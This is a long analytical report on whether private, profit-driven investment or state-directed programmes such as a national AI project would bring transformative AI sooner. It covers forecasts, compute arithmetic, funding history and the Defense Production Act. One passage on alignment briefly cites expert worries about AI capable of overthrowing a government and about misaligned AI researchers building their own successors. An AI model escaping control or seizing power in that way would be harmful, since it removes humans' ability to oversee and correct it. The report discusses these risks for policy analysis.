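# Whether profit-driven investment brings transformative AI sooner than state-directed development would

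## What the question asks and what sets the pace of AI

Private companies build almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals raise money from investors, or spend the profits of older businesses, and compete to sell these models. Some people think this arrangement will bring AI powerful enough to remake the economy sooner than any government would. Others think a state could go faster by pooling the money, chips and staff that rival firms now divide. A third group doubts that the economic system changes the date by much.

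In this report, profit-driven development means AI work funded with private capital in the hope of a return, with firms choosing the goals. State-directed development means AI work for which a government sets the goals and either pays the main costs or orders others to bear them.

### Transformative AI and its uncertain date

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky wrote it while choosing priorities for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. It also gives a more detailed test, which a system could pass in any of several ways. The system might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might do the tasks that made up most full-time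 jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of human labour. Or it might be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that has an effect of that size on its own. The bar is lower than for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because a system could be transformative while outdoing people in only a few fields.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found each somewhat ambiguous, so two people could agree about what AI systems can do in some future year and still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

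Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. On average, the experts also gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did.

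By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on that forecast, expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. These milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but the different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

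There is some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical prediction) had underestimated it even more. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Still, a good record over 18 months does not settle a question about general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains in *AI in 2030* that researchers can extrapolate scores on tests where AI already improves with scale, but do not know how much computing power general intelligence requires or whether the tests capture the hardest things people do.

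### Who pays, who chooses and who profits

"Profit-driven" and "state-directed" each cover three separate questions: who pays for the work, who sets its goal, and who keeps the returns. A single party fills all three roles at a private laboratory that sells its own models, or at a secret government laboratory, but in much of the economy the roles are split between private parties and the state.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the goal | Who keeps the returns |
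|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI laboratory | Investors and customers | The firm | The firm and its investors |
| Subsidised chip plant, as under the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Mostly the firm, with public grants or tax credits | The firm picks the product; the state attaches conditions, such as location | Mostly the firm |
| Defence contract | Taxpayers | A ministry | The ministry gets the system; the contractor keeps its fee and much of the know-how |
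| State-backed fund, such as China's national chip fund | The state, often beside private investors | The state picks the industry; managers pick the firms | Public and private owners, by their stakes |
| Secret government laboratory, such as wartime Los Alamos | Taxpayers | The government | The state, which can keep the results from everyone else |

The distinctions matter because an argument about speed usually concerns only one of the columns. A claim that investors can raise more money than a treasury concerns who pays, not whether a state could choose a better goal for the same money. The columns can also have different answers within one project, as they did for the ARPANET, the computer network from which the Internet grew. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, the Pentagon's research agency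 DARPA paid for the network and chose its purpose, which was to link computers at the sites of its contractors. Industry and universities built it, and much of the eventual return went to companies and users who had no part in the project.

Private funding does not guarantee a push for speed either. IBM invented the relational database, now the standard way of storing business records, but was slow to sell it because the technology would compete with IBM's existing products. A Berkeley project with money from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, spread the technology and revived commercial interest.

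### What moves AI forward

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings. In training, a computer feeds the model an enormous number of examples, usually text, and adjusts the settings after each batch so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

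More compute gives better predictions at a fairly regular rate. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the relation

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is training compute in FLOP and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Ten times as much compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor of 1.7, and the next tenfold increase removes 30 per cent of what remains. Steady improvement therefore calls for compute that multiplies year after year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, from more chips, longer runs and better processors.

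Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The best-known case is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the two experimentally. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 in those experiments, so its advantage grew with scale.

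Better data can have a similar effect. Developers filter out poor text, write or buy problems with answers that a computer can check, and train small models on the output of larger ones. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example of such a small model, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and needed about 3 per cent of its training compute.

AI development depends on skilled people, whose pay is the largest cost of a frontier model after compute. They take years to train, and their eventual employers often don't pay for that training. Many computing pioneers learned their trade on SAGE, an air-defence system that the US Air Force commissioned in the 1950s, and later worked for commercial firms.

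Putting a system into use also matters, because it exposes problems that nobody had foreseen. The National Research Council notes that ARPANET engineers got ahead of the theory of their day, and that the difficulties they met gave researchers new questions. Companies that sell AI models to the public learn in a similar way, and earn money as they do.

### From spending to effective compute

Three of these inputs combine in a simple relation:

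effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen since some base year. It usually includes gains from better data, because these are hard to measure separately.

A training run that costs $100 million, at a round 10^18 FLOP per dollar, uses 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed that scale in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law blog's summary of that report. Suppose that over the next year spending grows 3.5 times and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times, the recent rates in Epoch AI's figures. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency grows about three times, the annual rate that *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from the falling price of using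 open-weight models. The new run would cost $350 million and use 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP under the old methods, or nearly 16 times the effective compute of the first run.

If spending stays at $100 million, chips and algorithms still improve, and effective compute grows about 4.5-fold in the year. At that rate the developer reaches the 16-fold mark about ten months late. The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, about which there is little agreement. Epoch AI's best guess is around tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. If the rate is tenfold instead of threefold, the same freeze in spending delays the developer by less than six months.

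Both figures assume that the factors move independently, which is probably false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as compute grows. A developer who stopped scaling up would miss much of that gain. The finding comes from small experiments, which the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, so the exact share is very uncertain.

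Spending also pays for the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes algorithmic progress depend on experimental compute alone, with new ideas becoming harder to find over time. If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, a freeze in spending would slow AI more than the simple sum suggests. But the model also assumes that research labour never limits progress. If AI systems did the research themselves and improved algorithms quickly on existing chips, spending on new chips would matter less.

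### Who has paid since 1956

The Rockefeller Foundation helped to pay for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that the field treats as its beginning, and two of the organisers came from IBM and Bell Labs. Several firms started AI programmes in the 1960s but, according to the National Research Council, cut them back once they realised that commercial uses were many years away. For roughly three decades after that, American research depended largely on government money from DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, though this support shrank sharply in the periods known as AI winters. The government was also sometimes willing to wait a long time for results. Speech recognition, which interested DARPA in the early 1970s, led to a successful product for continuous speech on personal computers only in 1997. Companies became the main funders in the 2010s. Google bought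 DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion. In 2016 Karnofsky quoted a prominent researcher's view that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the 1950s.

### What "sooner" would mean

The claim that one arrangement brings transformative AI sooner is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened under the other, which nobody can observe directly. The National Research Council acknowledges that the record shows what federal money did for computing, but not how computing would have developed without it.

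The answer also depends on when state direction is assumed to begin. Governments might have led the work since 1956, in which case the question is whether they would have produced today's AI by now. Or a government might take charge today, in which case the question is whether it would make faster progress than companies from here. That government would inherit models, chips and trained staff that companies paid for, much as the companies of the 2010s inherited methods and graduates that governments had paid for. State-directed development might therefore have been slower since 1956 but could still be faster from now on.

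"Sooner" can mean an earlier start, a faster climb or an earlier finish, and one does not imply another. Suppose transformative AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of some starting year, though the true multiple is unknown. A programme whose effective compute grows 16 times a year reaches that level in two and a half years, and one that grows 4.5 times a year takes a little over four and a half. If the slower programme starts two years earlier, it finishes about a month after the faster one.

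Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which may come well after the technology is built. Epoch AI points out that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, so even a great advance in AI for biology would take years to reach patients. A secret state laboratory might build the decisive system first and still change the economy later than a company that sold a weaker one to the public.

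The date transformative AI arrives matters most to people who worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody has a reliable solution for very capable systems. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He also sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and warn against letting a misaligned one build its own successors. On these views, delaying such systems gives researchers longer to find a method that works, though the value of the extra time depends on what they can do with it.

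## The case that private capital and competition are fastest

Many people who want more time for alignment research think that private owners competing for profit advance AI faster than a government would, and so do many who want advanced AI as soon as possible. The two groups disagree about whether this speed is good.

In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued against nationalising American AI development and against slowing it down. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on AI data centres, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that AI companies would in effect become part of a government security project. According to a summary of the column, TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen thought that nationalising or slowing AI would make the United States lose its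 lead. In the closing passage, which he reposted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *The AI arms race* (2026), he called for "tech accelerationism mixed with capitalism" and wrote that the biggest risk was a government with the most powerful AI becoming the bad guy. That risk is a reason to distrust state control, but it does not show which arrangement is faster.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, says more bluntly that private capital moves "at the speed of light" while Washington moves like a committee. Its members would have a good deal to lose from government control.

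Critics of capitalism describe much the same pressure but object to it. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary in his newsletter Obsolete of an article he wrote for the socialist magazine, the journalist Garrison Lovely says that the vast majority of AI money goes into making the technology more capable, autonomous and profitable. Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, calls the constant pursuit of slightly better frontier models a corporate decision made under market incentives, and argues that nothing about the technology requires companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale. He contrasts the American laboratories with Chinese developers, who work under a different system and give away smaller models.

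The agreement between Cowen and the critics is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because Cowen uses the claim to defend the companies against the government and the critics use it to blame the companies for the pace. The claim therefore has to be judged by the argument for it. In its strongest form, the argument is that AI advances mainly by accumulating computers, and private owners profit from accumulating them. Firms also gain from replacing labour, while governments have other concerns. Rival firms try more methods than one planner would, and when a firm's method fails, the firm closes and its chips and staff go elsewhere.

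### Private owners and the accumulation of computers

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated Lovely's article in 2024. Erich Grunewald agreed that capitalist competition helps to drive AI forward but doubted that other systems would behave differently. Another commenter thought they would, arguing that AI progress comes mainly from accumulating computers and that capitalist institutions encourage this by letting people own physical capital and collect the income from it. On this view, Microsoft, Meta and Google were amassing computers because they expected to profit from owning them.

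The commenter then considered a planned economy, which could in theory spend 20 per cent of its GDP on computers, or roughly $6 trillion a year for the United States. But the politicians and officials who made the decision might gain no more from it than anyone else in the country. If an investment creates $100 billion of value, a founder who owns 5 per cent of the company gains $5 billion, while an official in a country of 340 million people who share the gain equally gets about $294. The commenter mostly took this as a point in favour of capitalism, but added that someone who thinks fast AI progress is bad could take it as a reason to rein capitalism in.

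Recent spending fits the argument. According to *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), an article on cooperation between Washington and the AI industry, capital markets now fund AI projects on a scale that would once have required a government.

Investors were responding to fast-growing revenue, and the work suited the cloud computing business that private firms already did well. According to the same article, infrastructure limits what private money can do, because companies need far more electrical power than they now have for their planned data centres.

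Rivalry adds to the pressure. David Cahn, an investor whom Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, described how Microsoft's spending pushes Amazon to spend more, and vice versa. Land, power and labour are scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to a rival, which gives it a reason to hurry that a single owner would not have.

The commenter's "mainly" may be too strong, though, because better algorithms also raise effective compute, perhaps by more each year than extra hardware does. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. If much of the progress happens this way, owning the most computers matters less than the commenter supposes. The argument regains some force if the best algorithms show their advantage only at large scale, as the small experiments described earlier suggest.

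The comparison between the founder and the official is also too simple. Hired managers run many large companies and own only a small share of them, though share-based pay brings their incentives closer to a founder's. Officials, meanwhile, want promotion and prestige, and they fear falling behind a rival country. Still, the argument does establish that private ownership makes huge spending on computers likely without anyone ordering it, whereas a government has to decide to spend the money and renew that decision every year.

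### Labour costs and the other aims of governments

In the same exchange, Lovely offered a different reason why firms would pursue AGI harder than governments. Firms try to maximise profit, and automation raises profit by cutting labour costs. Governments have to balance economic growth and military advantage against stability, popular support and their standing abroad, and AGI might help with the first two while harming stability and support. In his newsletter, Lovely describes an obedient AGI as "the worker capitalists dream of", since it would take no breaks, join no union and cost only the compute.

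A firm that pays 1,000 people $80,000 each spends $80 million a year on their wages. If AI does their work for $20 million, the firm saves $60 million. If this happened across a whole country, the government would collect less income tax, pay more in unemployment benefits, and face voters who had lost their jobs. Lovely adds that governments are more likely to pay for reducing existential risk, whereas firms tend to pass that cost on to society. That spending might well slow a government down.

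The market also seems to change firms that start with other aims. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that both companies began as attempts to keep AI out of the hands of unrestrained corporations, but that market incentives then turned them into corporations that guard investor value.

But the wage savings usually go to the firm that uses a model, not the one that builds it. In the example, the customer saves $60 million, and the AI company receives only what the customer pays for the model. If several companies sell models of similar quality, competition drives that price down, and most of the saving stays with customers. Developers still stand to earn a great deal from automating labour, but much less than the total wages at stake.

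Firms may prefer products to research because they can sell a product, while rivals can often copy a research result. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which reached the public before Google had a comparable product. The profit motive can also delay a finished technology, as it did when IBM was slow to sell the relational database. Schneier complains that companies run their models on every web search and every interaction with a phone. Chips used this way are not available for training or experiments at the same time, although the sales can help to pay for later chips. The profit motive therefore strongly favours AI that people will buy soon. That may not be the shortest path to transformative AI, but so far the two have coincided fairly well, because better general models have also been better products.

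### Many bets when nobody knows the method

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, makes a historical case for decentralised research. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, yet collapsed as the computer revolution took off elsewhere. The state controlled innovation at Zelenograd, a planned city near Moscow that was the Soviet centre for electronics, while many firms in Silicon Valley experimented independently.

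Frey's explanation draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners lack the local knowledge that people have about their own work. An engineer may know that one step in a process keeps failing, or have a hunch about a better one, without being able to prove it to a ministry. In a market the engineer can join a rival firm or persuade an investor, while under a plan the idea needs approval at every level of a hierarchy. This matters little when the product is standard, and Frey accepts that planners could manage such operations, but they struggled when the technology was uncertain.

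The gain from independent attempts is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are ten possible methods, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, and the chances are independent. A planner who backs one method succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If ten firms each back a different method, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

This assumes that the firms choose different methods. If investors follow fashions and the ten firms use only three methods, the figure falls to 27 per cent, and if all ten use the same method, it is back to 10 per cent. Cahn describes cloud companies matching each other's spending, and the leading language models share the transformer design, so rival companies may be duplicating one approach.

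A government can also back several approaches at once, as American agencies did when they paid many university groups and contractors to work on computing. In the calculation, the advantage comes from having many people who can decide independently, whoever owns the laboratories. A ministry that funds ten teams through one committee may get less variety than it intended, since the same few people judge every proposal, but a venture capital industry in which everyone reads the same pitches has a similar problem.

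Frey's own examples fit this reading better than a simple contest between markets and states. Silicon Valley did better than Route 128, the more hierarchical technology district around Boston, and both consisted largely of private firms. By 1980 Japanese carworkers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones. But Japan's closely coordinated companies put about two-thirds of their research into improving processes, and the country stalled when innovation moved to software. US government antitrust action against IBM and AT&T helped open the market to new firms. Frey worries about private concentration in AI too. In 2025 he put the Microsoft-OpenAI alliance's share of the commercial language model market at about 70 per cent, and Nvidia's share of specialised training chips at about 92 per cent.

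Frey's argument for many bets is also in tension with the argument about accumulating computers. If AI advances mainly through adding compute to a known method, building it resembles the standardised work that planners do well, and there is less need for many bets. If the method is still unknown, many bets help, but a large stock of chips is not enough. Frey thinks the method is still unknown, and notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks true AGI may need several more innovations. Frey's evidence against scaling is out of date, since he cited a score of about 5 per cent for language models on ARC, a reasoning test, and later systems have done far better. A defender of private development can reply that AI needs both new methods and large amounts of compute, because new methods have to be tried at large scale before anyone knows whether they work. That is plausible, but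 the two arguments still partly undercut each other, so their strengths do not simply add up.

Some writers think modern data will overcome Hayek's objection, but it helps less with research than it seems to. *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, an essay in New Left Review, discusses *Reinventing Capitalism*, a book that predicts data will replace prices as the main way of organising an economy. A planner with enough data might then know what Hayek thought only people on the spot could know. But data about past experiments is a poor guide to a method nobody has tried, and a planner still depends on subordinates who may have reasons to report success.

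### Closing what fails

Markets also shut down failing projects. A company that cannot persuade investors or customers runs out of money, and its engineers and computers become available to others. A government programme continues as long as politicians support it, which they may do because it provides jobs in their districts or because cancelling it would be embarrassing. Britain and France kept funding Concorde, the supersonic airliner, after it was clear that it would never repay its cost. Closing failing projects quickly could be an advantage in AI, where a few months of training on the wrong method can tie up a great many chips.

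This pattern has many exceptions. Governments sometimes cancel large projects, as the US Congress did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly dug particle accelerator in Texas. Large companies can fund a weak AI project for years with profits from search or software. Frey points out that non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival, slow the spread of know-how in the United States, so a failed firm's staff may not be free to join another.

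It is also unclear whether anyone would let a leading AI company fail. Schneier and Sanders propose that the government nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that the big AI companies are seeking ambitious and unconditional government support, and warns that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive. Government rescues would weaken the market discipline that was supposed to make the largest companies faster than a state programme.

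Quick closure can also end a good idea early. The firms that dropped AI in the 1960s, for example, were right about how long profits would take. In a market, projects close if they cannot attract money now, even when their methods are good but need another twenty years.

### Talent and who leads now

Cowen's main evidence, as TBPN Digest reports it, is that private companies built the strongest AI models, whereas the Manhattan Project succeeded in building the first atomic bombs through control from the top. Private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state plays a much larger part in the economy. Frey similarly observes that Chinese firms without strong political connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative.

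Cowen attributes the lead to organisation and pay. Top researchers command tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software projects. He expects that moving AI into government procurement would destroy the companies now making the progress. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, criticises proposals for publicly run AI that assume higher salaries are enough to hire and keep leading experts, and expects such plans to make incremental progress at best.

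*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, gives electricity as an example of an important technology that needed no crash programme. Armies depend on electricity for making tanks and missiles, yet private inventors and companies developed and spread it.

The example in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* shows that private development can be enough, but not that a government would have taken longer.

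Today's rankings are weak evidence for a similar reason. Companies have spent far more on frontier models than governments have, so their lead may come from the money and not from how they are organised. Governments' difficulty hiring is more persuasive, because extra money would not necessarily solve it. A government that took over an existing laboratory would start with its staff, but they would be free to leave, and many could find well-paid work elsewhere.

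## The case that a government could go faster

Governments have built very little frontier AI, so the case for them rests on what they could do if they tried. A state can spend money it never expects to earn back, and it has legal powers over suppliers, land and electricity that no company has. Since 2024, several writers and officials in the United States have called for a national AI project or predicted one. Most of them worry mainly about China, and speed is only part of their argument.

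### Aschenbrenner, the Commission and Gladstone

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction of a government AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of the project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would follow by 2030. He compared the change in political mood he expected to early 2020, when American politicians ignored Covid for weeks and then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

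Aschenbrenner presented a government AI project as a forecast, and said that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in industry. Most of his reasons for the project concern security and who controls the technology. He thought that startups could not keep Chinese spies out, and that no private chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. On speed, he wanted the project to gather the best scientists, use every available GPU (the chips that train AI) and put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions more. But he also wanted it to be able to use part of its lead for safety, so it might build faster and then deliberately slow down, for example by delaying a training run for three months if the alignment tests looked ambiguous.

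In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts and money for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the highest priority rating on AI supplies. Despite the programme's name, private companies would still have done much of the work. Garrison Lovely replied in The Obsolete Newsletter that the evidence behind the call was "threadbare". The recommendation includes no estimate of how much time such a programme would save.

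Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how an American superintelligence project could work. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers. They recommend first delaying China's progress, then securing the American laboratories, and only then pushing research forward, because China could steal whatever an insecure laboratory achieved. They believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, but outsiders cannot easily check this because many of their sources are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, some of them government employees, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day.

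### Powers that companies lack

A company can lose money for years, but only if its investors believe that profits will come eventually. A government can pay for a training run that will never earn anything, as it pays for submarines. It can also fund research that rivals would copy. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid suggests the possible scale. A tenth of American GDP is about $3 trillion, ten times what Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025. But much of the pandemic money replaced lost income, which required no new factories, whereas chipmakers could not produce $3 trillion of chips in one year. Harris and Harris also doubt that Congress would pay for a whole project unless AI had already proved as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, by which time it would probably be too late to build one securely.

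Large data centres and power lines need permits, which opponents can challenge in court. Congress can remove such obstacles by passing a law. In 1973, after lawsuits had held up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline for more than three years, Congress declared the project's environmental review sufficient and barred most further challenges. Oil began to flow in 1977. But oil companies owned that pipeline. A government can clear the way for private builders too, so this power does not by itself make a state project faster than a private one with government help.

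Electricity may be a harder limit. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, reports that waits for the largest gas turbines reached six years. In an emergency, the US energy secretary can order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity. A government at war could go further and ration electricity to households and factories to supply a data centre. That might provide power in weeks instead of years, though rationing would probably be unpopular with voters.

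Rival AI companies train similar models separately and hide their methods from one another. A single state project could also use all their chips for one training run and let their researchers share what they know. Epoch AI has calculated how large a run a national project could afford. A company could pool these resources only by buying its competitors, which competition law would probably forbid. But pooling would give up the variety that comes from independent attempts.

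Finally, a state can guard secrets better than a company can. It can vet and monitor staff, put soldiers around data centres and call on intelligence agencies. This would help a country win a race by slowing down rivals who would otherwise copy its work, but it would not speed up the country's own project. Better secrecy therefore probably delays the first transformative AI, whoever builds it.

### How the Defense Production Act works

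An American president who wanted suppliers to serve an AI project before other customers would use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains how the law works now.

Title I of the Act covers priority orders. Suppose the Pentagon wants 60,000 AI chips from an American supplier that delivers 100,000 a month, and cloud companies have already ordered all of them.

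1. The president finds that the chips are scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market.
2. The Pentagon places an order with a priority rating, which the supplier generally has to accept. The highest rating is DX, the one the Commission wanted for AI.
3. The supplier fills the Pentagon's order before its other orders. It also puts the same rating on its own orders for parts, such as memory, so the priority passes down the supply chain.
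4. The Pentagon pays for its 60,000 chips. The cloud companies share the other 40,000 and wait for the rest.

The supplier still makes 100,000 chips that month, so Title I speeds up the government's project mainly by slowing down everyone else's. This helps the overall pace only if the government uses the chips better. The order also has limited force abroad. Harris and Harris point out that factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips, and American law does not bind them directly.

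Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government add capacity through loans, subsidies and promises to buy. The sums have been small by the standards of AI. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year. The Defense Department asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, more than half of it for chemicals, critical materials and munitions. In April 2026 President Trump invoked Title III for natural gas, which could eventually help power data centres. Politics can influence where such money goes. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives the example of a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

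Title VII lets the government set up voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants some protection from competition law. It would be a natural route to the merger Aschenbrenner imagined, as long as the laboratories agreed.

The president cannot use the Act to seize a laboratory. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the original law included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953. The rest of the Act needs regular renewal and has lapsed twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with a priority rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency.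 The president can declare a national emergency, so that limit may not restrain a president who wants an AI project.

Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that the Defense Production Act was due to expire again in December, and that experts warned that nobody had tested such tools on frontier models. The government has mostly turned to the Act to oversee AI or gain access to it. The Biden administration used it to make companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). It came up again in February 2026 during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*), but neither case was an attempt to speed AI up.

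### Nationalisation, consortium or contracts

A project would have more or fewer of these powers depending on its form. Under full nationalisation, the state would own the laboratories and employ their staff. In a state-run consortium, the companies would keep their owners but pool their work under a government director. Under contracts, each laboratory would stay independent and sell the government what it asked for.

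| Power | Full nationalisation | State-run consortium | Contracts with private laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending without a return | Yes, but the state pays for everything | In part, since investors still expect a return | Only on the contracted work |
| Priority from suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for government orders |
| Relief from permits, and emergency power | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the government chooses to help |
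| Pooled chips and staff | Yes, though staff can resign | Yes, if the companies agree | No |
| Guarded secrets | Strongest | Strong at shared sites | Only for classified work |

Aschenbrenner thought the project could stop short of literal nationalisation. He suggested that the government might deal with the laboratories as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with them and the cloud companies. Older arrangements also mix public and private roles. Lockwood notes that a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and that firms such as IBM have built its computers.

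Harris and Harris favour a partnership, probably under the Department of Energy. Investors would keep paying for better models and would share the profits from any that the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors tend to neglect. This is more realistic than a project funded only by taxpayers, but it gives up much of the freedom to spend money without expecting a return. The more the project relies on ordinary contracts, the more it depends on the private incentives it was supposed to improve on.

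The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) goes further. Its author, the economist Sebastien Laye, describes a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts who were sceptical that a government could manage AI development directly. He proposes copying the American Covid vaccine programme, with the state setting targets and coordinating compute while companies and public laboratories do the research. Laye is certain that this would produce, within a year, AI able to do ten years of AI research in one, but he gives no calculation for that date.

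### Staff, secrecy, procurement and political will

The most obvious risk for a state project is that its researchers would leave. Aschenbrenner himself expected extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to quit. Harris and Harris say that many researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, so strict security rules could exclude some of the best people from the start. Others might object to military work. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* mentions a letter in which 856 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees urged their employers to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

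But signing a letter is much easier than giving up a career, and if the leading laboratories merged, researchers would have few other places to do frontier work. The project would also need fewer people if AI did more of the work. Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris that AI already wrote up to half of their code in early 2025. A government that took over late would depend more on chips and electricity, which it can commandeer, than on persuading researchers.

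Secrecy would also slow the exchange of ideas. Harris and Harris complain that gossip in Silicon Valley is a surprisingly reliable guide to what the laboratories will do next, but the leaks that worry them also help good methods spread. Aschenbrenner answers that companies had already stopped publishing their most important methods. On that view, a merged project would let hundreds of researchers share ideas they now have to hide from one another. This is a fair reply for the first year or so. After that, the project would still lack the new ideas that outsiders might have found, and it might divide its own staff into groups that cannot talk to each other.

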